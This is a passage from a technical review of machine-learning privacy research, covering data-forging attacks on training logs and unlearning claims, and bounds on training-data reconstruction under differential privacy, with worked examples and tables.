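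*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives efficiently checkable conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable. Every step sampled in its experiments met these conditions, including steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The paper's definition requires a forged batch to produce exactly the same weights, whereas Thudi and colleagues accept nearly the same weights. The proof covers forgeries that draw their replacements from the existing training data. Baluta, one of the researchers behind it, presents the proof as a possible way to settle copyright disputes.

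Whether a near match is good enough depends on how much honest replays differ. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this by replaying logged steps ten times. The table shows the largest errors, to the nearest power of ten, for a small digit-recognition network with batches of 100.

| Order of operations | Same type of graphics card | Different type |
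|---|---|---|
| Chosen for speed | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed (deterministic mode) | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

An error of 10⁻⁶ is 100 times what a verifier with the same type of card would normally see. At standard precision, replacing every record in a batch in Suliman and colleagues' tests led to errors at least 10,000 times as large as those from genuine records. With bfloat16, a coarser number format that speeds up training, the errors were still about 100 times as large.

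Replacing a single record in a large batch is easier because the other records stay the same. The errors in this case ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some forged steps had errors no larger than honest ones. Forging worked best when the model already had a low loss on the record, because the record's gradient was then small and many other records had similarly small gradients. Good replacements were harder to find early in training, when losses were high. The owner has to forge every step that used the record, usually one in each pass through the data, so a single bad match can expose the forgery.

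The verifier still has to choose a tolerance. A verifier who tests only on their own card might choose 10⁻⁸ and reject an honest log made in deterministic mode on another card. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would let in the honest log, but also some forgeries.

### Nearly equal weights and exact replay

If the verifier has the original hardware, software and random seeds, and training ran in deterministic mode, replaying an honest log should reproduce every weight exactly. Any difference then shows that the log does not accurately record the run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh study how to verify training by removing differences between machines. Without control over nondeterminism, the verifier can establish only that the replayed weights are close to the logged ones.

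Checking one step at a time hides how errors build up, because each check restarts from the logged weights. In a continuous replay, an error in one step changes the gradients in the next. If an error of 10⁻⁶ grew by 1% per step, it would reach about 0.02 after 1,000 steps. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that small errors grow into clearly different final models. Rounding errors in an honest training run can grow in the same way, so a continuous replay is a clear test only if the verifier can reproduce the original computation exactly.

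A forger could try to pass even an exact test by inventing records instead of taking them from the training set. Suliman and colleagues prove that this cannot work for fully connected networks with a batch size of one. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the input value multiplied by the gradient for that unit's bias, so dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient reveals the input.

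Averaging removes this protection. For a batch of b records with d input values each, and a first layer of d₁ units, infinitely many other batches have exactly the same gradient if

d × b > d₁ × (d + b).

For 32 MNIST images and a layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. Suliman and colleagues constructed such a batch, with a remaining error of about 10⁻⁷. But the altered images may have invalid pixel values, in which case a verifier can reject them. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact forgery made of valid images is computationally infeasible.

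### Newer defences

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how common suitable replacements are. Under certain conditions, the volume of records whose gradient lies within ε of a given gradient shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of input values and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing a record hardly affects its gradient. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times as strict reduces this bound by a factor of ten billion. They obtain the same rate for batches, and argue that a forger would need such unusual data that statistical tests could detect it.

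The result by Dixit and colleagues is compatible with the proof by Thudi and colleagues that forging can always succeed. The proof holds the tolerance fixed and lets the batches grow, while the newer result holds the batch size fixed and lets the tolerance shrink. Dixit and colleagues also describe the chance of finding a replacement at random, whereas a forger searches for one. Real datasets often contain near-duplicates, which give a similar gradient without looking unusual.

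*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent the owner from choosing the batches. A verifiable random function selects each batch, and anyone can check that the selection followed the rule. The owner also proves in zero knowledge that they trained on those batches. This makes it much harder to pick batches that imitate a missing record, but a random batch may still contain a near-duplicate of that record. The owner must therefore also prove how similar each record's update is to the deleted record's update, so that the verifier can flag suspicious cases.

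### Deletion claims and accusations

Forging matters most for machine unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model, for example after a deletion request under European privacy law. One common test is whether the model's weights are close to those of a model trained without the record. If a forged log that omits the record leads to the original weights, the original model passes this test, and the owner can do nothing and still claim to have deleted the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to check the unlearning procedure, because neither the final weights nor an ordinary log can prove deletion. Forbidding changes to the log wouldn't be enough, since the owner could write a new one.

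When a model's owner is accused of training on a record, a log that omits the record shows at most that the owner could have trained the model without it. Kong and colleagues argue that this creates reasonable doubt, but that is the standard for criminal trials. In common-law countries, a civil court hearing a copyright claim decides which account is more likely, and a log with replay errors thousands of times the normal size would hardly help the owner. The defence would also be harder to use against an author whose entire collection is in dispute, because forging errors rise quickly with the share of each batch that the owner has to replace.

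Forging has no effect on privacy audits that a developer runs before release, since the developer knows which records are members. It also doesn't change the false-positive rate of a test based on a randomly drawn code, because that rate depends only on the data owner's draw. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, it will still do so after the model owner rewrites the log. The model owner would also have to explain how the model learned the passage from the records that remain. If none of them contains it, batches of those records would probably not match the gradients from the steps in which the model memorised it.

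## How much a prior contributes to reconstruction under differential privacy

An attacker who already has most of the training data faces much less ambiguity than one who has only the weights. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study the extreme case of an informed adversary who knows the weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct that one. They accept that such an attacker is unrealistic, but chose it because a defence that stops this attacker also stops anyone who knows less, and because the same attacker is implicit in the definition of differential privacy.

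### Solving for the missing record

Against a simple model, the informed adversary needs no prior. Linear regression with a constant term sets its weights so that the errors on the training records add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by any feature. Suppose a hospital fits days = a × (earlier visits) + b to three patients and publishes a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The adversary knows two of the patients:

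| Patient | Visits | Days | Predicted days | Error | Visits × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The two errors add up to −0.5, so the third patient's error must be 0.5. The last column adds up to −1, so the third patient's visits multiplied by 0.5 must equal 1, which gives two visits. The model predicts 2.5 days for two visits, and subtracting the error leaves a stay of 2 days.

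Each additional feature adds an equation, so a record with thousands of features is no harder to recover. Balle and colleagues prove a general version that also covers logistic and ridge regression and works whether or not the model overfits. In the hospital example, the method would fail only if the model predicted the third patient's stay exactly, because that patient would then add nothing to either sum.

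### Turning weights into images

Neural networks don't allow such a direct solution, so the adversary trains a second network, the reconstructor, to find the missing image:

1. For each image in an auxiliary pool, the adversary trains a shadow model on the known records plus that image.
2. They train the reconstructor to output the added image when given the shadow model's weights.
3. They give the reconstructor the target model's weights.

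Balle and colleagues tested this on small classifiers, using 1,000 different missing images per dataset. The table shows the average squared error per pixel.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the adversary already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstructor, using weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstructor, using only the model's logits | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Reconstructor, starting weights unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

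The first row is a generous baseline, because nobody could pick the closest image without seeing the missing one. A reconstruction that beats it must contain information from the target model.

Replacing the CIFAR-10 pool with CIFAR-100 images made a negligible difference to the attack, though this is a mild test because the two sets are closely related. The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the target's starting weights, even with 5 million shadow models on MNIST. In these tests, knowing the random starting weights therefore mattered more than matching the distribution exactly.

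For MNIST classifiers trained with strong differential privacy, the reconstructor produced digits that were "realistic but wildly incorrect". It had learned from its pool what digits look like, so it could generate a convincing digit even when the weights held almost no information about the missing one.

### Multiplying the chance of a good guess

To separate the two contributions, Balle and colleagues define reconstruction robustness. Let π be the prior from which the missing record comes, and count a reconstruction as successful if its error is at most η. The baseline κ is the success rate of the best single guess by someone who knows π but never sees the model. A training algorithm is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no informed adversary succeeds with probability above γ. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that η and γ mean little by themselves, because both depend heavily on the data distribution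 and the measure of error.

With ε-differential privacy and δ = 0, the bound is

γ = κ × e^ε.

The proof compares the real model with one trained on an arbitrary fixed record z₀ in place of the missing record z. For any attack R that turns a model θ into a guess,

P(R(θ) is close to z, training on z) ≤ e^ε × P(R(θ) is close to z, training on z₀).

This holds for every z because the two training sets differ in one record, so we can average both sides over the prior. The model trained on z₀ contains no information about z, so any guess based on it succeeds with probability at most κ. The real attack therefore succeeds with probability at most κ × e^ε.

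At ε = 2, access to the model can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the missing record by at most e^ε, or about 7.4. If the best guess from the prior alone has a one in a million chance of being right, the model can raise this to at most about 7 in a million. If it has a one in ten chance, the limit is about 74 in 100, which gives the person whose record is missing little protection.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, give a tighter formula,

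γ = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ).

This formula multiplies the odds of a correct guess, rather than the probability, by e^ε. For a prior probability of κ = 0.1 and ε = 2, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which is a probability of 0.45. When κ is one in a million, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

Under this bound, a weak privacy guarantee can still prevent reconstruction. Suppose the adversary knows only that the missing record is a point in a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The chance of guessing it to within 0.5 is 0.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Even ε = 100, far too weak to hide membership, keeps that chance below 10⁻¹⁹². But a real attacker knows what handwritten digits look like, and a typical 1 is close to many other 1s, so a developer who calculated κ from the ball would greatly overestimate the protection.

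Real secrets also differ in how easy they are to guess. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the ε needed to keep an attacker's advantage, the share of the prior's errors that the model eliminates, below 0.05 even for the most guessable secret. For random nine-digit numbers, ε = 17.8 was enough. Names in company emails, which the surrounding text helps to predict, required 2.37, and nine-digit passwords required 0.25 because many people choose ones such as 123456789. Tests that plant random numbers in the training data can therefore make a model look much safer than it is for people with common passwords.

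### Bounds for private gradient descent

Developers usually train differentially private neural networks with DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it shortens any record's gradient longer than a limit C to length C, adds up the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every coordinate of the total. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) analyses this algorithm directly instead of relying on ε.

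The adversary sees the noisy sum of gradients at every training step, knows every record but one, and has a list of equally likely candidates for that record. The list might contain the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers on a car's licence plate. The attack subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy sum, measures how well each candidate's gradient aligns with the remainder, and picks the candidate with the highest total alignment over all steps.

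If each of T steps uses the whole training set, their upper bound on any attack becomes

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a. With ten candidates, one step and σ = 1, this is Φ(−1.28 + 1), or 39%.

The table compares the three bounds at ε = 2. The last column uses δ = 10⁻⁵. Its values are approximate ranges because that bound also depends on the share of the training set used in each step.

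| Candidates | Guessing alone | κ × e^ε | Odds × e^ε | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | no limit | 88% | 58–68% |
| 10 | 10% | 74% | 45% | 15–21% |
| 100 | 1% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 2–3.5% |

The attack came close to the DP-SGD bound in most tests. On MNIST, its success fell as the shortlist grew from 2 to 2,048 candidates, and the bound stayed fairly tight up to about 1,000 candidates for ε below 10. The bound also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, unlike a privacy audit, which gives a lower limit on leakage.

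The same ε can give quite different protection. At ε = 4 with ten candidates, the bound on reconstruction success was about 20% when each training step used 1% of the records and 35% when it used 99%. The candidates' appearance hardly mattered, since the attack did as well when the target and the other candidates were random noise as when they were digits.

Removing parts of the adversary's knowledge had a much larger effect. When the attack on MNIST didn't subtract the gradients of 128 other records, it did no better than guessing. In a separate test, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle removed the shortlist and left the adversary with only the image size and valid pixel range. That attack didn't start to work well until ε was between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

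### Attackers without a data prior

Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024) object in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* that an attacker who already has a shortlist containing the missing record has little reason to reconstruct it. The attacker in their analysis knows only how many values a record contains, but can alter the model during training. Such tampering is possible in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without exchanging their data.

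The attacker replaces the network with a single weighted sum of the input values and uses that sum as the loss. The gradient for each weight is then the corresponding input value, so without privacy protection the gradient is an exact copy of the record. Under DP-SGD, the attacker gets a noisy copy. For a record of N values and one step, its expected correlation with the original is at most

1 / √(1 + Nσ²).

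With σ = 1, the correlation is 0.30 for 10 values and 0.03 for 1,000. A copy with a correlation of 0.03 looks like random noise. But at the same noise level, the attacker in the earlier example, who had ten candidates, could be right up to 39% of the time. With 100,000 candidates, the limit is below 0.1%. The noisy copy contains too little information to reconstruct the record, but it may contain enough to pick it out from a few known candidates.

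Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker probably falls between these extremes. Their bounds don't cover an attacker who lacks the missing photograph but trains a diffusion model on similar ones and uses it to remove noise. They recommend reporting their figures together with the worst-case ones.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) considers attackers who know the distribution of images but have no shortlist of candidates. It divides the attacker's typical error by the error of the best guess from the prior alone, so a ratio of 1 means that training revealed nothing useful. In the simplest case, where a record consists of k independent values from the same normal distribution and training reveals at most b bits about it, the ratio is at least 2^(−b/k). Ten bits could therefore halve the error for a record with 10 values, but reduce it by at most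 about 7% for one with 100.

Real images are more predictable than this, so Bourne and Allison estimate from a sample how much uncertainty the distribution contains. Even against an attacker who also knows all the other records and sees every step of training, they could guarantee some reconstruction error on several image datasets at an ε above 10. The guarantee is an average over the distribution, so an unusually predictable image may have less protection.

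### Worst-case or realistic attackers

Private training reduces accuracy, which is the main reason to assume a realistic attacker rather than a worst-case one. In one test by Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 62% accurate at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10 and 94% without privacy. According to *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), organisations that use differential privacy have argued that the worst case doesn't match the risks they see in practice. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) shows that assuming even a slightly weaker attacker can give much stronger guarantees, though it recommends that developers publish these alongside the worst-case guarantees.

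The argument for assuming a worst-case prior is that nobody can control what attackers will learn later. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions about attackers' knowledge "very brittle" because a future data release can invalidate them. Suppose an attacker has a million candidates for a record when a developer releases a model with ε = 2, and a leak elsewhere later cuts the list to ten. The limit on the attacker's chance of success rises from 7 in a million to 45%, and the developer can't add noise to a model that people have already downloaded.

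*On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011) argues that guarantees that rely on an attacker's uncertainty can also fail when an organisation publishes more than one result. If a hospital publishes its exact number of diabetic patients, an attacker who doesn't know the other patients learns almost nothing about Alice. The attacker would also learn almost nothing about her from the number of diabetic patients excluding Alice. But if the hospital publishes both numbers, the attacker can subtract one from the other to find out whether she has diabetes.

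Levi and Dagan (2026) consider the worst case over data distributions as well. They prove that, for a standard problem of estimating an average, any algorithm that is accurate on every distribution is open to reconstruction on some distribution. When the training set is about as large as accuracy requires, an attacker can recover a constant fraction of its records. But the attacker designs that distribution to suit the algorithm, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary photographs or medical records are equally exposed.

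Recent work on the bounds combines the two positions. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows every record except the target, about which they may be uncertain. This assumption also covers attackers who planted some of the other records. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies such a bound to attackers who see only the algorithm's output, since they can do no better than an attacker who also knows the other records.

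This seems a reasonable compromise if the developer chooses κ for the best-informed plausible attacker and the records that are easiest to guess. An attacker with a wrong prior can only do worse than the bound allows, but setting κ too low promises protection that the model doesn't provide. Swanberg and colleagues warn against using their bounds as a blanket reason to weaken privacy. Their formula also requires the attacker's uncertainty about different targets to be independent, which may not hold for the genetic records of two siblings.
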